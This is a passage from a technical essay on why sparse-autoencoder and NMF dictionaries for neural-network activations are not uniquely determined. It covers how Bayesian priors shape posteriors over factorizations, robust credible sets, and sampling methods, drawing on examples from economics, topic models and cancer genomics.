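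The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature vectors. Even if the parts it found for "Einstein" make sense, the network may not build "Einstein" from them. The breakdown could be a second useful description, with the same ambiguity as the first.

The stitching results show that the features depend on the size of the SAE, which the researcher chooses. They don't support the equal-fit premise, because the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest.

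Leask and colleagues' results conflict less with Peng and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. More than half of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had a close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to add new features. The main disagreement is over whether the features that persist are basic units of the network. Peng and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen sparsity can make features merge or split, so the composition Leask and colleagues saw at the sizes they tested may not settle that question.

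Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation need not be unique if it only has to predict or control behaviour. On this view, dictionary A is a good choice for detecting fraud and B for sorting invoices, and nobody needs to decide which is true. But an auditor who used B to certify that the network cannot recognize fraud would be wrong if a later neuron computes A1.

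## What a posterior over factorizations says when the data cannot decide

When several dictionaries fit equally well, a Bayesian analysis can assign a probability to every possible factorization. An auditor could then report, for example, a 60% probability that a network has a fraud feature. If the data don't determine a feature, the posterior sometimes spreads widely over the alternatives, as we would hope. But an apparently neutral assumption can also produce a very narrow posterior around the wrong features.

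### Bayes' rule for a factorization

The analysis starts with a prior, p(W, H), which gives the probability of each dictionary and set of coefficients before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, p(X | W, H), is the probability of the observed activations if W and H are correct. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(W, H | X) = p(X | W, H) · p(W, H) / p(X).

Minimizing squared error corresponds to a likelihood proportional to exp(−‖X − WH‖²/2σ²), where σ is the assumed size of the noise. This depends on W and H only through their product, P = WH. Applying Bayes' rule to the factorizations that share a product P therefore gives

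p(W, H | P, X) = p(X | P) · p(W, H | P) / p(X | P) = p(W, H | P).

The data cancel out. Among factorizations with the same product, the prior alone determines the relative probabilities, and no amount of data changes them.

*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes this as a general property of models with more parameters than the data can determine. It also cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that such models cause Bayesians no real difficulty, because a prior whose probabilities sum to one always yields a well-defined posterior. That is true, but it also means software can return a posterior without any sign that part of it is just the prior.

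The supplement to *Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis* (Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit, 2024) gives a simple example in which the data determine only the sum of two numbers. Suppose the sum is 4 and each number has a standard normal prior. With unlimited data, the posterior for each number still has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, even if the true values are 0 and 4.

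The data still affect the posterior by narrowing down P, which rules out many factorizations. In the two-neuron example, the inputs rule out any value below 7/12 for neuron 1's share in feature 1, but they don't favour any value between 7/12 and 1 over another.

The prior can also decide between factorizations that fit almost equally well. When we added the inputs (4, 0) and (0, 6) to that example, only one dictionary fitted exactly. With σ = 1, a dictionary with a squared error of 2 has a likelihood 37% as high as the exact one, so a prior that favours the inexact dictionary by a factor of three outweighs the difference in fit. Activations normally contain no random noise, so σ is the researcher's choice of how much error to tolerate.

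### What more data does

In most statistical models, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. When the data determine only some of the parameters, the posterior for those parameters narrows in the usual way, but the posterior for the rest approaches their prior conditional on the values of the determined parameters. Poirier, Gustafson, and Moon and Schorfheide showed this, as Jiang (2018) summarizes in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*.

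Jiang proves a more general version that also covers models without a full likelihood. In the limit, the posterior puts no probability outside the identified set, and the prior determines the posterior's shape within it.

For example, suppose people in a very large sample report their age in completed years, and the average is 40.2. The true average age could be anything from 40.2 to 41.2. A flat prior gives a flat posterior over this range, and the central 95% credible interval runs from 40.225 to 41.175. A true average of 41.19 would fit the data perfectly but stay outside the interval however many people answered.

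Moon and Schorfheide proved that such credible intervals are generally too small by the classical standard, which requires a 95% interval to contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (Liao and Simoni, 2013) reports the same result for models that don't specify the form of the likelihood.

In the age example, the posterior at least covers most of the possible values. A posterior over factorizations can do much worse because each new input adds its own unknown coefficients. The prior applies to each new set of coefficients, so its effect on the features can build up.

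### A narrow posterior for two neurons

Scale every feature and every input in the two-neuron example to sum to one, and let a and b be neuron 1's shares in features 1 and 2. If an input contains feature 1 with coefficient h, it contains feature 2 with coefficient 1 − h. Neuron 1's share in that input is then

x = b + (a − b)h.

Suppose N noise-free inputs have shares between 5/12 and 7/12, including both extremes. As before, a can be anything from 7/12 to 1 and b anything from 0 to 5/12.

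To stay neutral, a researcher might choose flat priors between 0 and 1 for a, b and every coefficient h, and number the features so that feature 1 has the larger share. Every exact factorization then has the same prior density, so we might expect a flat posterior too.

But the posterior for the features also depends on how much room each pair of features leaves for the coefficients. To reproduce an input's share to within a small tolerance ε, h has to lie in an interval of length 2ε/(a − b). This interval is shorter when the features are further apart. The N inputs each contribute one such factor, so the posterior density of a and b is proportional to

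(a − b)^(−N).

This is highest when the features are as close together as the data allow, at a = 7/12 and b = 5/12, and the peak sharpens as N grows:

| Number of inputs | Values of a that fit | Posterior mean of a | 95% of the posterior lies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.583 to 1 | 0.607 | 0.659 |
| 50 | 0.583 to 1 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| 200 | 0.583 to 1 | 0.584 | 0.586 |

With 200 inputs, the posterior mean is only about 0.001 above 7/12. The features that generated the example, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, fit the data perfectly. But they are three times as far apart, so their posterior density is lower by a factor of 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵. A researcher who saw only the posterior would conclude that the data had determined the features almost exactly.

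The flat prior on the coefficients in effect applies the minimum-volume rule. *Probabilistic Simplex Component Analysis* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows this for any number of features. If the coefficients are spread evenly over all possible mixtures, the density of each noise-free input is one divided by the volume that the features enclose. The likelihood of N inputs is therefore the volume to the power −N, and the most likely dictionary is the one that encloses the data in the smallest volume. A researcher who chooses a flat prior may not realize that they are making the same choice as one who explicitly minimizes volume.

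Checking the model against the data might not reveal the mistake. Suppose the true features have shares of 3/4 and 1/4, and feature 1's coefficient is spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The inputs' shares are then spread evenly between 5/12 and 7/12. Features with shares of 7/12 and 5/12 and coefficients spread evenly from 0 to 1 would produce the same distribution, so the flat prior would pass every test based on these inputs even though it leads to the wrong features.

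### How other priors move the answer

A beta distribution generalizes the flat prior by making the density of h proportional to h^(c−1)(1 − h)^(c−1). It is flat when c = 1, and larger values of c make even mixtures more probable. Suppose half the inputs have a share of 7/12 and half have a share of 5/12. For c between 1 and 18.5, the most probable value of a is then

a = 1/2 + √(2c − 1)/12.

| c | Prior's 95% range for feature 1's coefficient | Most probable value of a |
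|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 18.5 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 1.00 |

Every dictionary in the table reconstructs the inputs exactly. If the prior makes strongly uneven mixtures unlikely, the features have to lie well outside the data for the inputs to be fairly even mixtures of them. With 200 inputs, the posterior for c = 5 has 95% of its probability between about 0.73 and 0.78, while the posterior for c = 1 is almost entirely below 0.59. Two researchers with these two values of c could therefore report narrow intervals that don't overlap, even though both fit the same data perfectly.

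Estimating c from the data would not solve the problem, because it assumes that the coefficients follow some beta distribution. No beta distribution fits the earlier case, where the coefficients are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3.

Other common priors also select features. An exponential prior on each coefficient adds to the negative log posterior a term proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which is the L1 penalty of an SAE. If the features have unit length and a flat prior, the most probable factorization minimizes a weighted sum of squared error and L1 penalty. In the poodle example with exact reconstruction, that factorization used the dictionary whose "dog" feature missed every poodle.

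For semi-NMF, the prior has even more influence, because we can replace feature 2 by w₂ − a·w₁ for any positive number a. If the priors on the features and coefficients are flat and unbounded, the total probability along this family is infinite and there is no valid posterior. A normal prior centred on zero for the entries of the features avoids this, but favours short feature vectors. If the original features have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the coefficients have a flat prior over the relevant range, the density is highest at a = 0.5, where the new feature 2 is perpendicular to feature 1. A prior chosen for convenience would therefore favour perpendicular features for two related concepts that the network represents with similar directions.

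A flat prior on the coefficients has a different effect in semi-NMF. Liu, Shao and Ma (2023), in *Probabilistic Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Maximum-Likelihood and Variational Inference*, assume that each feature's coefficients sum to one across the inputs and that all such sets of coefficients are equally likely. They show that maximizing the likelihood then approximately minimizes the dictionary's volume plus penalties for coefficients that are negative or don't sum to one.

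### When the prior contains real information

The minimum-volume answer is correct if the coefficients are spread evenly over all mixtures. In the two-neuron example, 200 such inputs would include some that were nearly pure. If the true features had shares of 3/4 and 1/4, the largest share among the inputs would be about 0.7475 on average, and the posterior for a would concentrate near 0.75.

Wu and colleagues prove that this works in general, assuming that the coefficients are spread evenly, that the noise is normal with a fixed variance, and that no feature is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one. With unlimited data, the maximum-likelihood dictionary is unique up to the order of the features. For three features, the noise-free inputs fill a triangle evenly, and noise blurs its edges. Because the form of the noise is known, one can mathematically undo the blur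 and recover the triangle, whose corners are the features.

This result requires the assumption about the coefficients. Wu and colleagues point out that without it, other solutions fit equally well even if there is no noise. Florens and Simoni make a related point about models that assume many individual quantities come from a common distribution. In these models, the data can determine the parameters of that distribution. The features in a factorization play the role of these parameters if the researcher knows how the coefficients vary from input to input.

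A prior on the coefficients is therefore informative if it describes how the features occur. A researcher who creates test data by mixing known ingredients in random proportions knows how they occur. In a study of chemical mixtures, earlier measurements might provide this information. For a language model, the researcher would need to know how strongly the network's features are active across ordinary text, which is hard to measure without already knowing the features. Many researchers believe that these coefficients are sparse, which is a substantive claim about the network. But an exponential prior also treats the coefficients as independent, which is wrong for "dog" and "poodle" if every poodle is also a dog.

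In *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses*, Munro and Ng (2020) model survey answers as coming from a few types of belief, with each group of people containing a mixture of types. Their prior on the mixtures is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two parts. They explain that a Dirichlet parameter below 1 means people in the same group mostly share a type, while a parameter above 1 means each group contains a fairly even mixture.

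Munro and Ng also used a prior to choose among factorizations. In a survey of American consumers, the first answer to each question was a favourable one, such as being better off than a year ago. They gave this answer extra weight in the prior for the first type, which they then interpreted as the optimistic type. They state this assumption openly, and it ensures that the same type appears in every posterior sample. But it also means that the existence of an optimistic type is partly assumed.

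### When a posterior shows the ambiguity

A posterior sometimes shows the alternatives. In the ring of six neurons with α = 0.5, exactly two dictionaries fit, one with a fraud feature and one without. Shifting both the neurons and the inputs one place around the ring turns either solution into the other. Any prior that treats all neurons alike, all inputs alike and all features alike therefore gives the two dictionaries equal probability. A correctly computed posterior would then give a 50% probability that there is a fraud feature.

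This would be a useful warning to an auditor, but the 50% figure comes from the symmetry of the prior and isn't evidence about whether later layers use the fraud feature. A researcher who thought one dictionary was nine times as plausible as the other before seeing the activations would still think so afterward.

The posterior can also show clearly that the data do not determine how to split the always-on neuron's activation. Two groups of features could share it in any proportion t. If the researcher knows that every coefficient is either 0 or 1 and gives the features a flat prior, the posterior for t is flat between 0 and 1 however many inputs there are. If the coefficients can take any value, their prior can again favour some values of t over others.

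A wide posterior can show that the data leave a feature undetermined. Before concluding from a narrow posterior that the data determine the feature, we need to know how much of the narrowing comes from the conditional prior.

### Trying every prior on the factorization

Ke and colleagues developed a way to measure this for the topic model latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). In LDA, the documents' word probabilities form a table P = WH, where the columns of W are the topics and the columns of H give each document's mixture of topics. Every column sums to one.

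They prove that this model is not identifiable, even if we ignore the order of the topics, for any number of topics from two up to the number of words or documents, whichever is smaller. If the topics are linearly independent and every word has a positive probability in every topic, there is a different set of topics that gives the same P. Topics drawn from the usual Dirichlet priors meet these conditions with probability one.

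Their smallest example has two words, two topics and two documents. They measure how concentrated a document is by adding up the squares of its topic shares, which gives 1 for a document with one topic and 1/2 for an even mixture of two. They then compare two priors:

- Each document has its own single topic, and the topics' word probabilities are uncertain.
- Each topic consists of a single word, and the documents' mixtures are uncertain.

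Both priors make every pair of word frequencies in the two documents equally likely, so no data could favour one over the other. But suppose the first document has 100 words, of which 50 are the first word. Its concentration is exactly 1 under the first prior, while the posterior mean under the second is about 0.505, almost at the opposite end of the possible range.

Ke and colleagues apply a method by Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) to find out how far the prior can move an answer. They keep the prior on P fixed, because the data can update it, and consider every prior on W and H that implies this prior on P. For each P, the prior that makes a quantity as small as possible puts all its probability on the factorization where that quantity is smallest. The lowest possible posterior mean is therefore the average of these minimums over the posterior for P, and the highest is the average of the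 maximums.

In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the model with an ordinary prior and draw many samples from the posterior.
2. For each sample, multiply W by H to get P.
3. Search the factorizations of that P for the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest.
4. Average the smallest values and the largest values separately. This gives the range of posterior means.

The same calculation gives a 95% robust credible set. Its lower end is the 2.5th percentile of the smallest values, and its upper end is the 97.5th percentile of the largest. The set has a posterior probability of at least 95% under every prior in the class.

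In the two-neuron example, P is known exactly, so the range for neuron 1's share in feature 1 is 7/12 to 1. This range is the same for 10 inputs as for 200, so the misleading precision disappears.

### Transparency at the Federal Reserve

Ke and colleagues applied the method to a question about the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. In October 1993, the Federal Reserve decided to publish transcripts of the committee's meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat had used LDA to study how this changed the discussions. Ke and colleagues analysed 148 meetings with 40 topics and measured the change in the average concentration of a meeting's topics, using the same sum of squares as above. For the part of each meeting about the economic situation, they report:

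| | Increase in topic concentration |
|---|---|
| Standard posterior mean | 31% |
| Standard 95% credible interval | 29% to 33% |
| Range of posterior means | 23% to 32% |
| 95% robust credible set | 19% to 35% |

These figures come from the article's introduction. The results section gives slightly different ones, with a credible interval of 29% to 34%, a range of means of 25% to 34%, and a robust credible set of 21% to 37%.

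The robust credible set is four times as wide as the standard interval, so the standard analysis overstated how precisely the data determined the increase. But concentration increased under every prior in the class. The increase also did not come from the prior alone, under which the 95% range was about −6% to 5.5%.

This quantity is probably more robust than a claim about one topic, because it averages over all 40 topics and many meetings. Ke and colleagues say other quantities are less robust, and refer readers to a regression in the supplement that adjusts for other influences, such as uncertainty about economic policy. But in that regression, the whole range of estimates for the effect of transparency is still positive.

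For the part of each meeting about monetary policy strategy, concentration still increased, by 20%, but the regression gave a negative effect of transparency, with an entirely negative robust credible set. Both signs hold for every prior in the class, and they differ because only one analysis includes the adjustments. A conclusion that is robust to the choice of factorization can therefore still depend on other modelling choices.

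They also define a measure of how exclusively a word belongs to one topic, but they report ranges only for concentration. Exclusivity is closer to the kind of claim interpretability researchers make when they label a feature.

### Limits of robust ranges

The range can be too narrow if the search misses some factorizations. Ke and colleagues took 200 posterior samples and tried 120 random factorizations of each. For the discussions of monetary policy strategy, the standard credible interval was 18% to 23% and the robust credible set was 11% to 22%. An exact search would produce a robust set that contains the standard interval, because the standard prior is one of the priors in the class. The search therefore probably missed some of the larger values, although rounding could also explain the difference of one percentage point between the upper ends.

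A faster version of the method searches only the factorizations of the single best-fitting P. It becomes accurate as the number of words per document grows, but Ke and colleagues warn that for short documents its ranges can be too narrow. A word missing from a document by chance has an observed frequency of zero, and enough of these zeros can create false anchor words, which make the factorization look unique. Setting a language model's negative activations to zero before applying NMF could cause the same problem.

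The method also keeps the likelihood and the prior on P fixed, so it doesn't test those assumptions. Ke and colleagues checked the prior by repeating the Federal Reserve analysis with flat priors on the topics and mixtures. The robust credible set was 22% to 36%, almost the same as before. For activations, the form of the likelihood may matter more, because there is no natural model of the noise.

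A more basic objection is that the class of priors is too broad. It includes priors that put all their probability on one extreme factorization, which perhaps no researcher believes. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem shows that this is the right class, and mention that one could instead consider only priors close to a chosen starting prior. For the two numbers whose sum is 4, the full class gives a range from minus infinity to infinity, which is correct but useless to anyone who has reliable information about either number.

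Still, comparing the standard and robust results shows how much the conditional prior contributes. Economists make this comparison in models of how shocks, such as a change in oil supply, affect the economy. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that in some applications, much of the apparent information in the standard posterior came from the conditional prior.

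*SVARs with breaks* (2024) describes Giacomini and Kitagawa's result that, with enough data, the range of posterior means approaches the smallest interval containing all the possible values. That interval can include values that no factorization has. In the ring, each dictionary either has a fraud feature or doesn't, but the range for the probability of a fraud feature runs from 0 to 1. It is clearer to report that a yes-or-no claim like this is true of some dictionaries that fit the data and false of others.

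We can also calculate a posterior for the feasible set itself. Liao and Simoni point out that this needs no prior on which member of the set is correct. With noisy measurements in the two-neuron example, the lower end of the range for a would be uncertain, because it depends on the largest share among the true inputs. The upper end would still be 1. The posterior would describe uncertainty about where the range starts, without making some values inside it look more probable than others.

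Plain semi-NMF has so many solutions that a range accounting for all of them would often be too wide to be useful. To narrow it, a researcher has to add an assumption, such as a limit on the number of neurons per feature, and argue that it holds for the network.

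## Computing and reporting many factorizations

Ke and colleagues' robust ranges start from a large set of posterior samples. No formula gives the posterior for NMF, so researchers approximate it with samplers, algorithms that move at random through possible factorizations and visit probable ones more often. A sampler often stays close to the solution it started from. Its output can then look precise even when very different dictionaries fit just as well.

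### The Gibbs sampler

Schmidt, Winther and Hansen (2009), in *Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization*, derived a fast Gibbs sampler that later work often uses as a baseline. They assumed normal noise with variance σ² and an exponential prior on every entry of W and H. The sampler redraws one part of the model at a time and holds the rest fixed.

To redraw feature c's value at neuron i, the sampler first subtracts the other features' contributions from row i of X. If Rᵢⱼ is what remains for input j, the least-squares estimate of the value is

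Σⱼ RᵢⱼH_cⱼ / Σⱼ H_cⱼ².

The sampler draws the new value from a normal distribution with variance σ²/Σⱼ H_cⱼ², truncated at zero. The normal distribution is centred slightly below the estimate because the exponential prior gives more weight to small values. The sampler redraws the coefficients in the same way, then redraws σ². After enough repetitions, the draws are samples from the posterior.

Schmidt and colleagues tried the sampler on a brain scan with 369 measurements at each of 256 positions. They explained the scan with two features, muscle and brain tissue. Drawing 40,000 samples took 80 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. They discarded the first half of the samples, which might still have depended on the starting values, and calculated a 90% interval for every entry of the two features. The intervals suggested that many small peaks in the single most probable solution might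 not be real.

Intervals for single entries don't show how the entries vary together. Schmidt and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the features can be linked to uncertainty about the coefficients. In the two-neuron example, changing feature 1 from (3, 1) to (8/3, 0) preserves the fit only if feature 2's coefficients rise. Combining values from different samples would therefore generally give a factorization that doesn't fit.

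### Label switching

Reordering the features doesn't change the fit, and most priors treat all features alike. With k features, the posterior therefore contains k! equally probable copies of every solution, or about 10¹⁵⁸ copies for 100 features. If a sampler moves between copies, "feature 1" refers to different features in different samples, which is called label switching.

Suppose the features in the two-neuron example appear in the order (3, 1), (1, 3) in half the samples and in the reverse order in the other half. Each feature then averages to (2, 2), and every coefficient to 1.5. Multiplying these averages gives activations of (6, 6) for both inputs, although the true activations are (7, 5) and (5, 7).

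Schmidt and colleagues avoided this by labeling the features in each sample based on a part of the spectrum where they could tell the two tissues apart. Without such knowledge, a researcher can match the features in each sample one to one with those in a reference dictionary.

Matching corrects the order of the features, but matched features can still differ. In the ring of six neurons with α = 0.5, the matching can pair the "fraud" feature of dictionary A with the "invoices" feature of dictionary B, at a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their average is (0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0), which belongs to neither dictionary. It is most active on the forged invoice and equally active on the phishing email and the genuine invoice. The averaged dictionary and coefficients still reconstruct the activations with an error of only about 1%, which would hardly reveal the problem. Researchers should check whether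 the matched features form separate groups before averaging them.

A sampler that explored the whole posterior would visit every ordering of the components equally often. If label switching never occurs, the averages are easier to interpret, but the sampler has explored only part of the posterior and may have missed other solutions too.

### Why samplers stay near one solution

The Gibbs sampler moves in small steps when the noise is low. In the two-neuron example, feature 1's coefficients are 2 and 1, so with σ = 0.01 its entries change by about 0.01/√5, or 0.004, at a time. To get from (3, 1) to (8/3, 0), the second entry has to move by 1, which takes a random walk with steps this small tens of thousands of rounds. With a tenth of the noise, it would take about a hundred times as many. Adding inputs also makes the steps smaller.

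Separate solutions are even harder to reach. In the ring, the dictionary halfway between the two solutions has a squared error of 0.125, even with the best nonnegative coefficients. With σ = 0.01, its likelihood is lower than that of either solution by a factor of about 10²⁷¹.

In *Rapid Posterior Exploration in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2016) tested this on a matrix from Laurberg and colleagues that has two exact solutions. They enlarged the matrix to 500 by 500 and added noise, then started Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that uses gradients to make longer moves, at one of the solutions. The factorizations kept from its 10,000 samples all lay within about 0.01 degrees of one another.

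Their alternative was a tree search borrowed from robotics. It picks a random target, finds the nearest factorization already in the tree, and steps from there towards the target as long as the fit stays good enough. The search varies only the matrix Q that transforms the features within the data's main subspace. For 1,162 BBC articles, 6,045 words and four features, this means searching over the 16 entries of Q instead of the 28,828 entries of the two factors.

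The tree search found distinct solutions for the enlarged matrix, but its results on real data depended heavily on the assumed noise. With normal noise, the approximate posterior contained only one factorization for each data set, because even slightly worse fits had very low probability. When Masood and Doshi-Velez instead assumed that all errors up to a fixed limit were equally likely, the tree search kept between 2 and 57 factorizations on average, depending on the data set, while HMC still kept one. Raising the limit produced many more factorizations for two of the data sets. For activations, a researcher's choice of tolerance could therefore determine whether the posterior contains more than one factorization.

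### A small weighted set of factorizations

In *A particle-based variational approach to Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Masood and Doshi-Velez replaced the long chain of samples with fewer than 100 distinct factorizations, few enough for an expert to inspect. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate 20 small random matrices with 12 rows, 12 columns and three underlying features. Factorize each from five random starts.
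2. For each of the 100 results, calculate the two 3 × 3 matrices that turn the SVD of the small matrix into its NMF.
3. Apply these matrices to the three largest components of the real data's SVD. Make all entries nonnegative, add small random entries for any further features, and run an ordinary NMF algorithm from there.
4. Give each resulting factorization a weight, so that the weighted set approximates the posterior as closely as possible.

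In step 3, the transfer, the transformations from small problems provide varied and fairly good starting points, so the NMF algorithm finishes sooner than it would from random values.

The weights in step 4 minimize the Stein discrepancy, which measures the mismatch between a set of weighted points and a probability distribution. The discrepancy has the form vᵀKv, where v contains the weights and K depends on the similarity between factorizations and on the gradient of the log posterior at each one. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so finding them is a standard optimization problem.

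Because the discrepancy uses the gradient of the log posterior, it gives little information about the relative probabilities of isolated solutions. Suppose two solutions lie far apart, with almost no probability between them. Making everything near one of them ten times as probable adds a constant to the log posterior there, which leaves the gradient unchanged. A weight of 0.3 on one solution is therefore not reliable evidence that its posterior probability is 30%.

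Masood and Doshi-Velez used two models. The first had the same normal noise and exponential priors as the Gibbs sampler. In the second, each feature's entries sum to one, and the prior is uniform over all such features. The second model's likelihood stays constant until the squared error is 8% higher than in the worst of 50 ordinary NMF runs, then starts to fall. Many researchers also disregard small differences in fit, but the constant likelihood makes alternative solutions more likely to appear.

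They tested the method on nine data sets: four collections of face photographs, three images with up to 204 wavelengths per pixel, posts from internet newsgroups, and records of patients with autism. The factorizations had between 6 and 20 features. The results differed by method:

| Method | Normal noise | Flat likelihood for good fits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Best or second best | Best approximation in the least time |
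| Random restarts | About as good as transfer, usually slower | Good and varied, but slower |
| Gibbs sampler | Competitive with transfer | Not applicable |
| HMC | Good fits | Good fits, but little variety |
| Adjusting all factorizations together by gradients | Rarely did well | Generally worst |

Under the flat likelihood, increasing the number of HMC samples from 5 to 50 barely improved the approximation because the samples were nearly identical. On the Olivetti face dataset, the HMC dictionaries looked the same, while those from the transfer method differed visibly. Some features looked like faces and others like patterns of light and shadow.

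The alternatives would also have led a researcher to different conclusions. In the newsgroup posts, the top word for a computing topic was "card" in two factorizations but was missing from the top 15 in a third, which emphasized "chip" instead. A topic about space included "ftp" and "server" in one factorization, and "moon" and "launch" in two others. When classifiers used the coefficients to predict a post's category, the factorization that worked best for "Talk" was one of the worst for "Science", although the factorizations had almost the same reconstruction error.

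For the autism records, the number of topics that included epilepsy, asthma or attention deficit disorder varied widely between factorizations. The AUC for predicting later medical problems, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, varied by about 0.1. A doctor with only one factorization could have misjudged how prominent a subtype was in the data.

The transfer step may help less with activations. In a synthetic test with ten true features, low-rank transformations gave good starting points, but rank-ten transformations did not. With 100 features, three would start from transferred directions and the other 97 from small random values. The advantage over random restarts also shrank as noise increased.

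### Current practice in cancer genomics

Cancer researchers regularly use Bayesian NMF. The matrix counts how often each of 96 types of mutation occurs in each tumour, and the features, called mutational signatures, can reveal causes such as tobacco smoke or ultraviolet light. *bayesNMF* (Landy, Basava and Parmigiani, 2025) presents a faster sampler for these counts.

The standard Gibbs sampler for counts first divides every count among the signatures, which adds one unknown for each combination of mutation type, tumour and signature. Landy and colleagues avoid this by drawing a proposed value from the simpler model with normal noise. They then accept or reject it with a probability that corrects for the difference between the two models. This made the sampler 3 to 30 times faster.

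The sampler also estimates the number of signatures by giving each one a switch that includes or excludes it and by penalizing larger dictionaries. Early in the run, the data have little influence on the switches, so the sampler can try many combinations. Landy and colleagues keep the last 1,000 samples, select those with the most common combination of switches, and report the mean and a 95% interval for each entry. To name the signatures, they match those in each sample with COSMIC, a public catalogue, and take a majority vote.

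On data from 32 types of cancer, another program, SignatureAnalyzer, often found twice as many signatures as bayesNMF. For melanoma it found 76, compared with 10 for bayesNMF. In 34 cases, only bayesNMF assigned a catalogue signature to a cancer type. In 28 of these, SignatureAnalyzer had found a different signature that received some of bayesNMF's votes but not a majority. Reporting the votes therefore explained much of the disagreement, which a single answer from each program would not have done.

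The intervals are still subject to the sampler's limits. In simulations, the faster sampler agreed with the standard one about as well as two standard runs agreed with each other. But the signature proportions in the simulated tumours were spread evenly over all possible mixtures, which helps the data determine the features, so the results are less informative about data with several equally good solutions.

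A prior can improve a factorization by adding outside information. *Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Correlated Mutation Type Probabilities for Mutational Signatures* (Lang, Landy and Parmigiani, 2025) used the COSMIC catalogue to estimate which mutation types tend to occur together and built this into the prior. Accuracy improved, especially with few tumours. However, as Landy and colleagues note, the catalogue's signatures are estimates from data, so the prior could carry over mistakes from earlier factorizations. No comparable catalogue exists for the features of a language model.

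Variational methods are faster than sampling. They fit a simple distribution to the posterior, but it usually covers only one solution and is too narrow. Gibson, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian non-parametric non-negative matrix factorization for pattern identification in environmental mixtures*, nevertheless found that variational 95% intervals contained the true coefficients at least 95% of the time in simulations with up to 40% added noise. Every simulated feature was zero for at least half of the chemicals, which made the features easier to determine. The result shows that variational intervals can contain the true values at the intended rate under favourable conditions, but not that they would reveal separate solutions.

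### Restarts, ensembles and the feasible set

**Random restarts** find each solution with a frequency that depends on how the starting values are chosen. If 90 of 100 runs end at one solution and 10 at another, a different starting distribution could reverse the ratio with the same data and prior. Laursen, Maretty and Hobolth (2022), in *A flexible model-based framework for robust estimation of mutational signatures*, ran 500 starts for 500 rounds each but continued only from the best one, so their restarts did not give a range of solutions.

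**Ensembles of SAEs** apply the idea of random restarts to much larger models. Researchers can use them to match features and to measure how much a study's result varies between runs. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests whether features from 15 SAE dictionaries can steer a network's estimates of galaxy distances. Thirteen did worse than steering with the difference between two average activations. Results varied between seeds by more than the size of the effect, so a study with one seed could have reached almost any conclusion about SAEs for this task. Reconstruction error did not identify the better dictionaries in advance.

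As with restarts, the reappearance probability of a feature in an ensemble is not a posterior probability.

**Sampling the feasible set** aims to cover every factorization with the same fit. Laursen and Hobolth (2021), in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions*, developed a method for any number of features. Sawall, Andersons and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands*, explain how it works. Starting from one factorization, the algorithm replaces a feature wᵢ by

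(1 − λ)wᵢ + λwⱼ,

where wⱼ is another feature chosen at random, and adjusts the coefficients so that the product stays the same. It calculates the smallest and largest λ that keep all entries nonnegative, draws a value between them, and moves on to the next feature. The run stops when the ranges of the entries have almost stopped growing.

In the two-neuron example, with each feature scaled to sum to one, λ can be anything from −1/2 to 1/3 when the algorithm first changes feature 1. At these limits, neuron 1's share of feature 1 is 1 and 7/12 respectively, the ends of the feasible range. The algorithm finds them in one step, while the Gibbs sampler could need tens of thousands of rounds.

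The algorithm can't jump between separate parts of the feasible set. In the ring with α = 0.5, both limits for λ are zero for every pair of features, so the algorithm never leaves its starting dictionary and gives a zero-width range for every entry. Running it from several random starts would be an easy way to reduce the risk of missing other parts of the set.

The points it produces are not posterior samples either, because their density depends on the beta distribution the user chooses for λ. Sawall and colleagues recommend one that favours the ends of the interval because the algorithm then finds the full range sooner. To obtain a posterior, a researcher would have to weight the points by a prior, which sets the relative probability of factorizations that fit equally well, and correct for how often the algorithm visits each region.

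An algorithm for real activations also needs a tolerance. The original algorithm keeps WH fixed, so it misses factorizations whose product differs slightly. Sawall and colleagues' extension for noisy data allows small negative entries, which takes more computation. In plain semi-NMF, λ has no lower limit, while the 1% rule excludes almost every mixture of two features. An algorithm that follows the rule would have to change which neurons a feature uses and accept small changes in error.

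### Uncertainty about one input

In a variational SAE, the encoder gives each coefficient a mean and a variance for the current input, and the network draws the coefficient from this posterior distribution. The posterior does not describe uncertainty about the dictionary, because the features are still a single set of learned vectors.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs on a small language model, with 2,048 features of which 256 could be active on each token. When the network learned its own variances, processing the same token twice with the same trained dictionary selected very different features. On average, only about 11% of the features selected in either pass were selected in both, compared with 7% by chance.

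The noise also damaged the reconstruction, which explained 33% of the variance, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Baker and Li found that the noise was at least 80 times as large as the typical gap between the last selected feature and the first rejected one. The variation therefore came mainly from adding noise before a hard selection rule and doesn't measure how well the activations determine the coefficients.

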